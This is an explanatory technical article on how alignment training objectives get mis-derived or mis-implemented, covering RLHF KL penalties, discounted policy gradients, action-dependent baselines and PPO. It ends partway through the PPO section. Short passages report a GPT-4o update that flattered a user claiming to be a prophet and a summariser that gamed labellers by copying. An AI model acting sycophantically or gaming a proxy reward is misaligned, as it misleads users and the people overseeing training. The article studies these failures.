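# Flawed derivations of alignment objectives: documented cases, how common they are, and what catches them

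## How a training objective is derived, and how a derivation can mislead

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and much of that work is training. Developers adjust the parameters of a language model that already writes fluent text until its responses do well on some measure of what people want. A training method usually comes with a derivation, a chain of mathematical steps from an objective (the quantity to maximise or minimise) to a loss or an update rule that a computer can run. Anyone who wants to know what a training run pushes a model toward relies on that derivation.

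Some derivations contain a false step or rest on an unstated assumption. In other cases the algebra is correct but the code computes something else. Either way, training optimizes a different objective from the one in the paper, often with no outward sign, because the loss still falls and benchmark scores may be good. Researchers have documented such errors in reinforcement learning, preference learning and the training of large language models, including some in widely used software.

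### The RLHF objective and its solution

Many of the cases concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people to compare responses and fit a reward model, which scores responses, to their choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score well. The model being trained is called the policy, written π, because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. A second, frozen model, the reference policy π_ref, represents the starting point and is usually the instruction-following model from the first step.

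The policy should maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π || π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy produces for it, and r(x, y) is the score from the reward model. E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π || π_ref) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ], with y again drawn from π

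KL(π || π_ref) equals zero when the two policies agree and grows when π puts weight on responses that π_ref makes unlikely. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref. The order of the two policies matters. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then KL(π || π_ref) is about 0.64, while the swapped version KL(π_ref || π), which averages over the reference policy's responses, is about 1.61. When the policies are close, the two values are nearly equal, which is one reason a mix-up can go unnoticed.

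The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy because the reward model is only a fitted approximation. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the recipe to OpenAI's GPT-2 and explained that the penalty keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. When they removed the penalty in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". According to Lambert, a KL penalty remains the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026.

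This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy takes the reference policy's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and divides by Z(x), the number that makes the results sum to one. The proof starts by putting both terms of the objective under one average and dividing by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), that expression is the log ratio between π and π_ref · exp(r/β). Dividing π_ref · exp(r/β) by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π*, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π || π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is π*.

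If the reference policy assigns equal probability to two responses with scores 1 and 0, the optimal policy picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% of the time at β = 0.5, and almost always at β = 0.1.

The formula predates the method that made it famous. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits it to Peters and Schaal in 2007 and to Go and colleagues in 2023, and Ziegler and colleagues printed it in 2019. The proof in the appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) covers any reward function but only "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning that the policy can be any distribution. A neural network with a fixed number of parameters does not meet that condition.

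The formula also describes the optimum of the objective, but training may not reach it. Ziegler and colleagues checked this on a task where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so they knew it exactly. They estimated the highest reward achievable at each distance from the reference policy. After two million sampled continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the trained policy's reward was still significantly below that estimate. Longer training mostly closed the gap.

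### From human choices to a reward

People do not hand out scores like r(x, y). They choose between responses, and a statistical model has to turn the choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of being preferred, and a response that leads by one point has a 73% probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the collected comparisons, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. It still assumes that one number captures each response's worth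 and that people's choices scatter around those numbers in one particular way.

Combining the closed-form solution with the Bradley–Terry model gives direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons with a single loss and no separate reward model.

### Why the gradient has two parts

Training changes the parameters θ of the policy in small steps, each along a gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. For the expected reward this direction is the policy gradient. At first sight there is nothing to differentiate, since the score of a given response does not depend on θ. What depends on θ is how often the policy produces that response. The score-function identity, ∇π = π · ∇log π, deals with this:

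∇E[ r(y) ] = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y) = E[ r(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

A program can therefore sample some responses, compute the direction that would make each one more likely, ∇log π(y), multiply it by that response's score, and average the results. Because probabilities sum to one, ∇log π(y) is zero in expectation, so subtracting a constant from every score leaves the expected result unchanged. Practitioners do this to reduce noise.

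The trouble starts when the sampled quantity depends on θ as well, as the log ratio in the KL penalty does. Let a policy choose response A with probability p and response B with probability 1 − p, and let f be the quantity to average. The average is p·f(A) + (1 − p)·f(B). If f changes with p, the product rule gives its slope as

[ p·f′(A) + (1 − p)·f′(B) ] + [ f(A) − f(B) ]

The first bracket comes from the sampled quantity and the second from the sampling. In ordinary supervised learning, the data are fixed, so the second bracket never arises. For a reward, the first bracket is zero, so only the second remains.

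Let f be the log ratio, with a reference probability of one half for each response and p = 0.8. Then f(A) = log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and f(B) = log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. Their slopes are f′(A) = 1/0.8 = 1.25 and f′(B) = −1/0.2 = −5. The first bracket is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0. The second is 0.47 + 0.92 = 1.39, which is the true slope of the KL divergence. Moving against this slope would bring p back toward one half, as a penalty should. But a program that samples a response, computes its log ratio and differentiates that number gets 1.25 80% of the time and −5 the other 20%. Each update looks like a correction, but the updates average to zero, so the penalty has no average effect on p.

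Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the general rule. For any quantity f that depends on θ,

∇E[ f(y) ] = E[ ∇f(y) ] + E[ f(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

Tang and Munos call the first term the path-wise derivative and the second the score-function derivative. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, computes only the first when applied to a sampled value. So differentiating an unbiased estimate, one whose average equals the true quantity, can produce a biased gradient, one whose average differs from the gradient of the stated objective. In a small test with 100 possible responses, they started a policy away from its reference and tried to bring it back by differentiating the sampled log ratio. The divergence grew, probably because the updates were pure noise that made the parameters drift.

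The same log ratio does its job when it sits elsewhere in the program. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the score and trained on the combined reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Reinforcement learning then treats R as a constant and computes only the score-function term. For the log ratio, the other term averages to zero, so omitting it doesn't change the expected gradient. The penalty can either restrain the model or merely add noise, depending on where the code adds it, even though the stated objective looks the same in both cases.

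### Five ways to go wrong

Errors between an objective and a trained model fall into five broad kinds.

- A step in the derivation is false. Because the logarithm always rises, someone might conclude that maximising the average probability of the observed choices is the same as maximising their average log-probability. Lambert warns that it is not: a model that gives two choices probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30 beats one that gives 0.60 to both on the first measure, and loses on the second.
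- The derivation needs an assumption that nobody states. The closed-form solution for π* holds for a policy that can take any shape, and the condition easily drops out when a later author applies the formula to a particular network.
- The value is correct and the gradient is wrong. The sampled log ratio estimates the KL divergence without bias, and differentiating it gives zero on average.
- The code departs from the formula. The RLHF penalty applies to the whole response, but Tang and Munos found code that adds up a separate penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) and ignores how an early token changes the ones after it.
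- The method works, but for a reason other than the one given. One popular estimate of the penalty, known as K3, adds a correction to the log ratio purely to reduce noise. When a program differentiates K3, all of the restraint on the policy comes from that correction, an effect that Tang and Munos call "completely incidental".

A single case can belong under several of these heads. K3 is also a correct value with the wrong gradient.

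Unstated assumptions are the hardest to list because they don't appear in the text. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) tried to list them for reward models by tracing the idea back through economics, psychology and control theory. They separate assumptions, which researchers state openly, from presumptions, which researchers carry along as habits of practice. One presumption on their list is that finite data suffice to find optimal solutions in complex environments. They also observe that reinforcement learning developed around fixed rewards, whereas human preferences change over time. A proof that begins "let r be the reward function" assumes fixed preferences without saying so.

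A paper's formula can also differ harmlessly from its code. Ziegler and colleagues omit the minus sign from their reward model's published loss. Minimising the formula as printed would train the reward model to give its lowest scores to the responses people chose. Labellers preferred the sentiment model trained with this reward model to the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons, so the code evidently had the right sign.

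### Bugs and poor proxies

The same project produced a much more consequential sign error, which was a coding bug rather than a flawed derivation. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the model produced fluent but low-scoring text instead of gibberish. Their account agrees with the formula if "the reward" means the combined quantity R. Reversing R alone would favour text that is improbable under the reference policy, which would produce gibberish. Reversing the penalty inside R as well restores the penalty's original sign and leaves only the score reversed. The optimum is then π_ref · exp(−r/β), which favours natural language with the lowest scores. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers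 were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They later suggested giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

The derivation in that episode was correct. The code didn't match the formula, and the fix was to restore the signs. When the derivation itself is wrong, checking the code against the formula is misleading, because the code can match the paper line by line, pass every test the paper suggests, and still train the model toward something other than what was intended.

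Code that departs from its formula is closer to a bug, but people copy it as part of the method. Tang and Munos traced the gradient errors they found to two open-source training libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, and to the published pseudocode of GRPO (group relative policy optimization, which scores each response against others for the same prompt). Later projects borrowed the design. Researchers disagree about whether it is a bug. According to Tang and Munos, Zhang and colleagues noticed in a concurrent paper that K3 enforces the swapped KL penalty, and discussed it as one possible penalty design. Tang and Munos insist that it is a mistake. Their view seems better wherever a paper states the intended penalty and its code applies the swapped one, even if the swapped penalty has merits as a deliberate choice.

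A third problem looks similar from outside, but the derivation is valid, the code follows it, and the reward measures the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues also ran into this when they trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts using 60,000 human comparisons. The model became what they call a "smart copier", with whole sentences copied from the source making up 98% of its sentences for the news articles and 71% for the Reddit posts. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit.

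OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a disagreement between the researchers and their labellers. The labellers favoured summaries that copied from the source text, but the researchers judged the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They explained that labellers wanted to work fast and could do so by following a simple rule, "if the summary copies, then select it". The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't tell them to penalise copying. The researchers had not set out to teach a preference for copying, though it did have a benefit. By their count, 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model were accurate, against 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written examples.

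Lambert describes a later case in which a reward missed its aim. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made it so sycophantic that it affirmed a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Lambert writes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when they give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. Checking the algebra would not have exposed this problem or the earlier one with the summaries. Ziegler and colleagues blamed the summary problem on the quality of their data, and they planned to collect future comparisons in batches so that they could catch careless labelling before training on it.

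## Discounted policy gradients: an update that follows no objective

Much of reinforcement learning deals with agents that act many times in a row, such as a program playing an Atari game, and that may receive a reward after each action. Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Discounting reduces noise, because fewer chance events come between an action and the rewards credited to it. It also changes what training optimises, and several of the field's most cited papers describe that change incorrectly.

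### The missing factor

Let R_t be the reward at step t of an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. The discounted objective is

J_γ = E[ R_0 + γ·R_1 + γ²·R_2 + … ]

and the undiscounted objective J is the same sum with γ = 1. Researchers usually care about J, which in a game is simply the final score. The gradient of J_γ involves the action value Q_γ(s, a), the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, counting time from that moment. Sutton and colleagues showed in 2000 that

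∇J_γ = E[ Σ γ^t · Q_γ(S_t, A_t) · ∇log π(A_t|S_t) ], summed over the steps t

This is the policy gradient of the previous section, applied at every step. The discount enters it twice, once inside Q_γ and once as the outer factor γ^t, which shrinks the contribution of late steps because J_γ hardly counts what happens there. Most algorithms leave out the outer factor and estimate

E[ Σ Q_γ(S_t, A_t) · ∇log π(A_t|S_t) ]

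This is not the gradient of J_γ. It isn't the gradient of J either, since that would need undiscounted action values.

Practitioners have a good reason to omit the outer factor γ^t. At γ = 0.99, it gives step 500 a weight of 0.7%, so an algorithm that keeps it learns almost nothing from the later part of a long episode. The omission is so routine that the university course slides for UFAL's *NPFL122, Lecture 6* reproduce a standard textbook algorithm with a note that γ^t has been removed from the update.

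Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, showed that several popular algorithms lacked the factor, so their inventors were wrong to say that the algorithms estimated the gradient without bias. Sutton and colleagues contributed to the confusion when they suggested learning the action values from the states an agent meets while following its policy. Thomas pointed out that those states have the right weighting only when there is no discounting or when the goal is average reward per step.

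Thomas also tested the difference with an agent that moved from position 0 to position 1 in small steps. The best action at each point was equal to the position, but the policy had a single adjustable number, which set its average action everywhere. The best compromise is 0.5 without discounting and lower with it, because discounting makes early positions count for more. The corrected algorithms found the lower value, while the usual ones stayed near 0.5 even at γ = 0.5. The usual algorithms were evidently not maximising J_γ, and Thomas could identify what they did maximise only in special cases.

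### Why no objective fits

In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) proved that the discounted policy gradient update is not, in general, the gradient of any smooth objective. Their argument uses a standard test from calculus. If a policy has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and an update with components F₁ and F₂ is the gradient of a smooth objective, then the derivative of F₁ with respect to θ₂ must equal the derivative of F₂ with respect to θ₁, because both are the same mixed second derivative of the objective. If they differ, summing the update along some closed loop in parameter space gives a nonzero total. A gradient would give zero, because the objective has the same value at the start and end of the loop.

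The counterexample needs only two states. In state s₁, action a₁ leads to state s₂ without a reward, and action a₂ ends the episode. In s₂, a₁ earns a reward of 1 and a₂ earns nothing, and the episode ends either way. The policy picks a₁ with probability σ(θ₁) in s₁ and σ(θ₂) in s₂, where σ is the logistic function. The agent therefore collects its reward with probability σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), and the reward comes one step late, so J = σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂) and J_γ = γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂). Writing σ′ for the slope of σ, the three candidate updates are:

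| | Component for θ₁ | Component for θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of J_γ | γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) | γσ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) |
| Gradient of J | σ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) | σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) |
| Usual update | γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) | σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) |

The usual update takes one component from each true gradient. Differentiating its first component with respect to θ₂ gives γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), and differentiating its second with respect to θ₁ gives σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). These would be equal if the update were the gradient of an objective. Their difference, (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), is positive for every γ below 1 and all finite parameters, so no such objective exists. The difference can be tiny, about 0.0006 at γ = 0.99 with both parameters at zero.

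The same thing happens in larger problems because the usual update is half of a product rule. Nota and Thomas rewrite the undiscounted objective as

J = Σ d(s) · V_γ(s), summed over the states s

Here V_γ(s) is the discounted value of starting from state s. The weight d(s) is the probability of starting an episode there plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits. Both depend on the policy, so the gradient of J has one term for the change in V_γ and another for the change in d. The usual update equals the first term alone, so it only partly accounts for how the agent's choices affect which states it reaches. When γ = 1, d(s) depends only on where episodes start, so the second term is zero and the update is the true gradient.

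### Updates that approach the worst policy

An update that isn't a gradient can still improve the policy. In the two-state example, both components of the update are always positive, so each small step raises both J and J_γ. But Nota and Thomas constructed another example in which the update lowers both.

Here the policy has a single parameter θ and picks a₁ with probability p = σ(θ) in every state. In the starting state, a₁ earns 1 and a₂ loses 1. In the next state, a₁ loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, while a₂ earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. The undiscounted return is 198p − 99. To keep the arithmetic simple, Nota and Thomas set γ = 0, which leaves only the first reward, so the discounted return is 2p − 1. Both returns are highest when the agent always picks a₁.

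The usual update instead lowers p. The starting state contributes 2σ′(θ), and the next state contributes −4σ′(θ) because, with γ = 0, its action values include only the immediate reward and not the 100 that follows. The total is −2σ′(θ). The correct discounted gradient would ignore the second decision, since its outer factor is 0, and the undiscounted gradient would include the 100. The usual update gives the second decision full weight but includes only its immediate reward. With exact updates and suitable step sizes, θ falls without limit and p approaches zero, where the discounted return is −1 and the undiscounted return is −99.

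With only one parameter, this update does have an objective, −2σ(θ), but it is a terrible one. Lacking an objective and training a bad policy are therefore separate faults. This second fault also differs from ordinary short-sightedness, in which an agent takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 much later, because the short-sighted choice scores higher under the discounted objective.

Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist in long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher. They also argue that the shared parameter is realistic because a neural network uses the same weights in every state. The construction does not show how often practical tasks have this structure.

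### Eight algorithms and their papers

Nota and Thomas wanted to see whether researchers understood what they were computing, so they reviewed the paper behind every policy gradient algorithm in Stable Baselines, a popular open-source library. Using the library's full list kept them from selecting only bad examples. The eight algorithms were A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, SAC, TD3 and TRPO. They read each paper's theory and pseudocode and checked several public implementations, including code from the original authors or their organisations for five of the eight.

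All eight algorithms omit the outer factor, and only one of the papers draws attention to it. Two papers make false statements about gradients:

- Mnih and colleagues, who introduced A3C in 2016, write that ∇log π(a_t|s_t)·R_t is an unbiased estimate of ∇E[R_t], where R_t is their symbol for the discounted return from step t onward. Summed over an episode, these terms estimate the usual update, which need not be the gradient of anything.
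- Wu and colleagues define a discounted objective in their 2017 paper on ACKTR and then equate its gradient with a formula that has no γ^t. They don't describe the formula as an approximation.

The SAC paper, by Haarnoja and colleagues (2018), contains a subtler mistake. They acknowledge that discounted policy gradients usually don't optimise the discounted objective, but add that "they optimize average reward" instead, and cite Thomas. Thomas proved only that, in tasks that never end, the biased natural-gradient algorithms follow the average-reward gradient if a certain condition holds, for example if the policy has no influence on which states occur. In the abstract, Thomas more loosely calls the existing algorithms "more appropriate for the average reward setting", so a reader could easily miss the condition. In tasks that do end, average reward is not a useful objective, because every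 policy ends up in a final state, where it earns nothing.

Two more papers present the correct discounted gradient and then propose updates without the factor, leaving readers to assume that the two agree. Nota and Thomas call a sixth paper, ACER, misleading but not strictly false. For example, its claim that several formulas are interchangeable "without introducing bias" is true only relative to a starting formula that is already biased. Nota and Thomas find no misleading claims in the PPO paper, because it describes the gradient of a temporary objective that the algorithm builds from each batch of data.

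### What the 2026 revision changed

The 2019 version of the paper had a faulty step of its own. Nota and Thomas argued that if an objective is continuous, its mixed second derivatives must be equal, but a continuous function may not even have a first derivative. They also stated the theorem for functions of a single variable, where it is false because every continuous update in one variable is the derivative of some function. The revised proof reaches the same conclusion by starting from the update, whose derivatives are continuous in the two-state example. Any objective with that gradient would be twice continuously differentiable, so its mixed second derivatives would be equal.

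The revision's wording is also more careful. In 2019 Nota and Thomas wrote that most policy gradient methods "do not follow the gradient of any objective". They now write that the update "need not" be a gradient, which is all that a counterexample can show. In tasks that last one step, for example, the update is a gradient. They similarly revised the other example, where they first wrote that the methods converge to the worst policy and now write that exact expected updates approach it while the parameter diverges.

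The largest retreat is in the claims about other researchers' algorithms. The 2019 version applied its analysis to every state-of-the-art policy gradient method that Nota and Thomas knew of, including PPO, TRPO, ACKTR and SAC. The revised theorem covers only the expected update summed over an episode, under the current policy and with exact action values. It excludes natural-gradient methods such as ACKTR, and methods such as SAC that reuse old data and reward randomness. PPO and TRPO optimise temporary objectives with the data held fixed, and those objectives do have gradients. The criticism of ACKTR now applies to the equation in its paper, not to the algorithm, and the error in SAC's paper is an overstated citation. The survey therefore supports a conclusion about how researchers described their updates, but it doesn't establish that eight widely used algorithms have no objective.

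### Why the methods still work

*Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) reports that these algorithms still learn without the factor and that restoring it can make them perform worse. It proposes a different correction for the bias. One way to explain these results is to stop treating J_γ as the target. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of J, the objective most people wanted originally. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) takes a similar view when the goal is undiscounted, and adds that discounted values may be easier for a network to represent.

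In *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025), Wang, Zhou and colleagues proved that the biased updates still reach the best achievable value when the policy has separate parameters for each state. This is consistent with the example above, which depends on states sharing a parameter. For more general policies, they showed that the mismatch shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches one. These results make the methods' success less surprising, but in their revision Nota and Thomas still call the precise reason for it an open question.

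Language-model training mostly avoids the problem. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives when the response ends. Because every response ends, developers can set γ = 1. The factor γ^t is then 1 at every step, so omitting it changes nothing. However, Lee and Ryu (2025) point out in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* that most convergence proofs assume γ below 1. Without discounting, a small change in a policy can make its value jump. In one of their examples, an agent that never leaves a state earns 0, while an agent with any chance of leaving, however small, earns −1. They proved that such jumps cannot occur among policies that give every action some probability, as language models normally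 do.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, to reduce noise on long responses, several RLHF implementations still keep the discount γ slightly below one when they estimate how much better each token was than the average alternative. This discounts the value estimates without a matching outer factor, though Wang and colleagues' bounds suggest that the effect shrinks as γ approaches one.

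## Action-dependent baselines and PPO: gains that came from the code

A paper can present correct mathematics and good results even though the mathematics did not produce the results. Two well-documented cases in reinforcement learning are action-dependent baselines, a family of methods for reducing noise in the policy gradient, and PPO, the field's default policy gradient algorithm. In both, researchers traced most of the improvement to details of the code.

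### Why subtracting a baseline is harmless

A policy gradient estimate from a single action can be very noisy. Suppose an agent picks action A with probability σ(θ) = 0.8 and otherwise picks B, where A earns 101 and B earns 99. The true gradient of the expected reward is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. But ∇log π is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, so the estimate, ∇log π times the reward, is either 20.2 or −79.2. The estimate has a mean of 0.32 and a variance of about 1,581.

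A baseline φ(s) is a number subtracted from the reward to reduce this noise. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged because ∇log π averages to zero. The usual choice is the expected return from the state, V(s), which is 100.6 here. The two possible estimates become 0.08 and 1.28, which still average 0.32, but the variance drops to 0.23. In practice V(s) is unknown, so a second neural network has to learn it.

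### Letting the baseline depend on the action

In principle, a baseline that also depends on the action can remove more noise. Subtracting 101 after A and 99 after B leaves no noise at all, but it leaves no gradient either. Once φ depends on the action, φ(s, a)·∇log π(a|s) averages ∇E[φ(s, a)] instead of zero, so the program has to add that quantity back:

ĝ = [ Â − φ(s, a) ] · ∇log π(a|s) + ∇E[ φ(s, a) ]

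Here Â is the estimated advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the state's average. A fixed φ, even a poor one, adds no bias to the estimate ĝ, but ĝ has low noise only if the program can compute the second term accurately.

Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Prop*, managed this for simulated robots, whose actions are continuous, such as joint torques. They trained a critic, a network that predicts the return from each action, and used a linear approximation to it as φ. The average of a linear function depends only on the average action, so the second term needs no sampling of actions. The critic could also learn from old data, which policy gradient methods normally cannot use. They wrote that Q-Prop reduces variance "without adding bias". On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, it reached an average reward of 4,000 with about a tenth of the samples TRPO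 (trust region policy optimization) needed. On the harder Humanoid task, it passed 2,500 after 14,750 episodes, while TRPO got no higher than 918 in 30,000.

Two other groups let φ be any neural network. They wrote the action as a function of the policy's parameters and random noise, so they could differentiate φ through the action and estimate the second term with little variance. *Action-Dependent Control Variates for Policy Optimization via Stein's Identity* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2017) reported a score of 3,847 on Humanoid, against 2,207 with an ordinary baseline. *Backpropagation through the Void* (Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues, 2017) reported "drastically reduced variance" and solved a pendulum-balancing task in about 2,070 episodes instead of 6,240.

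In this literature, "unbiased" means that the new baseline adds no bias beyond what the method already has. These methods usually omit the outer discount factor, as the previous section described, and many use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which reduces noise by relying partly on the learned value function and so adds bias when that function is wrong.

### Three sources of noise

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much noise such a baseline could remove. Four of Q-Prop's five authors (Gu, Turner, Ghahramani and Levine) were among them, so this was partly a group re-examining its own result. They split the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts:

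Σ = Σ_τ + Σ_a + Σ_s

- Σ_s comes from visiting only some of the possible states.
- Σ_a comes from trying only one action in each state.
- Σ_τ comes from seeing only one of the ways that events could unfold after that action.

Only Σ_a depends on φ, and a perfect action-dependent baseline reduces it to zero. Its maximum advantage over an ordinary baseline is therefore the part of Σ_a that the ordinary baseline leaves. In the example above, suppose that luck after the action adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the reward, which makes Σ_τ 16. The ordinary baseline cuts the total variance from about 1,597 to 16.23, and a perfect action-dependent one cuts it only slightly further, to 16.

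Tucker and colleagues found much the same pattern in a simple steering task where they could compute the variances almost exactly. They then measured the variances on Humanoid and HalfCheetah during training by repeatedly sampling new actions and new continuations from the same state. With plain discounted returns, Σ_τ was so large that even a perfect action-dependent baseline would barely have helped. With GAE, which shrinks Σ_τ, a perfect one would have reduced the variance noticeably. But baselines have to be learned in practice, and the learned action-dependent baselines left about as much variance as the learned ordinary ones. Both left far more than a perfect baseline would, so learning the ordinary baseline more accurately seemed likely to help more than adding the action to it.

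### What the released code did

If the new baselines did not reduce the variance, the reported gains must have come from somewhere else. Tucker and colleagues looked for their source in the code accompanying the three papers.

They found it in a routine step of Q-Prop's code. Many programs divide the learning signal, here Â − φ(s, a), by its standard deviation in the current batch to keep the updates a steady size. Dividing the entire gradient by one number would change only the length of the step, but Q-Prop's code divided the first term of ĝ and not the second. The pseudocode in Gu and colleagues' paper subtracts the signal's mean but doesn't divide the signal.

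In the running example, this can help or hurt, depending on the critic. With a perfect critic, the second term already equals the true gradient of 0.32 and the first contributes only noise, so dividing the first term by 10 cuts the variance from 16 to 0.16 without adding bias. If the critic instead wrongly rates B two points above A, the second term becomes −0.32, and the first averages 0.64 to correct it. Dividing the first term by about 10 removes most of that correction and leaves a total of about −0.26, which pushes the policy toward the worse action.

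Tucker and colleagues tested the explanation by dividing both terms. Over ten runs per task, the corrected Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, while the released version beat both. On CartPole, a simple task with discrete actions, the three methods hardly differed. They also found that the code for IPG, a follow-up method by some of the same researchers, divided only one term. The IPG paper had analysed unequal weights on the two terms as a deliberate way to trade bias for variance, but the code applied a different weight from the one the paper analysed.

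Liu and colleagues reported that their action-dependent baseline reduced variance by up to six orders of magnitude compared with an ordinary value baseline. They had not added a separate state baseline to the comparison because GAE already subtracts a value estimate. But their code fitted the value function poorly, which left a large average error in the advantages for any further baseline to remove. When Tucker and colleagues added a baseline that depended only on the state, it reduced the variance about as much as the action-dependent one.

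The other problem was that the program fitted φ to the current batch of data and then used it to compute the gradient from the same batch. A sufficiently flexible network can memorise the batch, in which case Â − φ shrinks to zero and the learning signal disappears. Liu and colleagues had disclosed this, called the bias small, and tried fitting φ to earlier batches instead, which did not seem to improve results on two tasks. Tucker and colleagues updated the policy before refitting the baseline, and found that the action-dependent baseline then did no better than an ordinary one. The original, biased version was still the best method on Humanoid, but it was unstable on HalfCheetah.

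The code from Grathwohl and colleagues had two bugs. It used different advantage estimators for their method and the one they compared it with, and it measured the variance of a gradient that neither method used. They fixed the first bug and thanked Tucker for reporting a bug in their reinforcement learning code. With both bugs fixed, Tucker and colleagues saw no improvement over an ordinary baseline on the pendulum task. The bugs affected only the experiments with continuous actions, not the paper's other results, which include faster learning on two tasks with discrete actions.

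The evidence is strongest for Q-Prop, because changing one term removed the gain. The evidence does not refute the derivations. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) still derives action-dependent baselines as a way to reduce variance without bias, and the algebra is correct. The measurements also do not rule out a benefit in other settings. Tucker and colleagues expect one where a single action matters a great deal, such as a step that takes the agent over a cliff. They could not check a fourth method, by Wu and colleagues, because its code was not yet available.

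They also used their variance measurements to improve the value function. The benchmark tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, but the usual value network isn't given the number of steps left, so it can't account for how little reward remains near the end. They had the network predict an average reward per step, multiplied this by the discounted time remaining, and added a correction for the state. TRPO with this value function outperformed TRPO with either kind of additional baseline.

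Variance reduction may not fully explain why even ordinary baselines help. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyses natural policy gradient, an algorithm that rescales its updates, when it learns from one sampled action at a time. Without a baseline, every positive reward makes the chosen action more likely, so the policy can permanently settle on mediocre actions it happened to choose early. Subtracting the expected reward means that a below-average reward makes the action less likely. The paper proves that the algorithm then reaches the best policy, even though the variance of its estimates is unbounded with or without the baseline. The baseline helps here by making the updates less aggressive.

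### PPO's unlisted changes

TRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization) both reuse a batch of data for an update, which is safe only while the new policy stays close to the one that collected the data. TRPO limits the KL divergence between the two policies. Unlike the RLHF penalty, this limit compares successive versions of the policy. PPO replaces the limit with a cheaper device called clipping. Let ρ be the new policy's probability of a sampled action divided by the old policy's. PPO maximises the average of

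min( ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

where clip holds ρ within the given range and ε is typically 0.2. If an action turned out well, the objective rewards making it more likely until ρ reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the expression is constant, so the gradient from that sample is zero.

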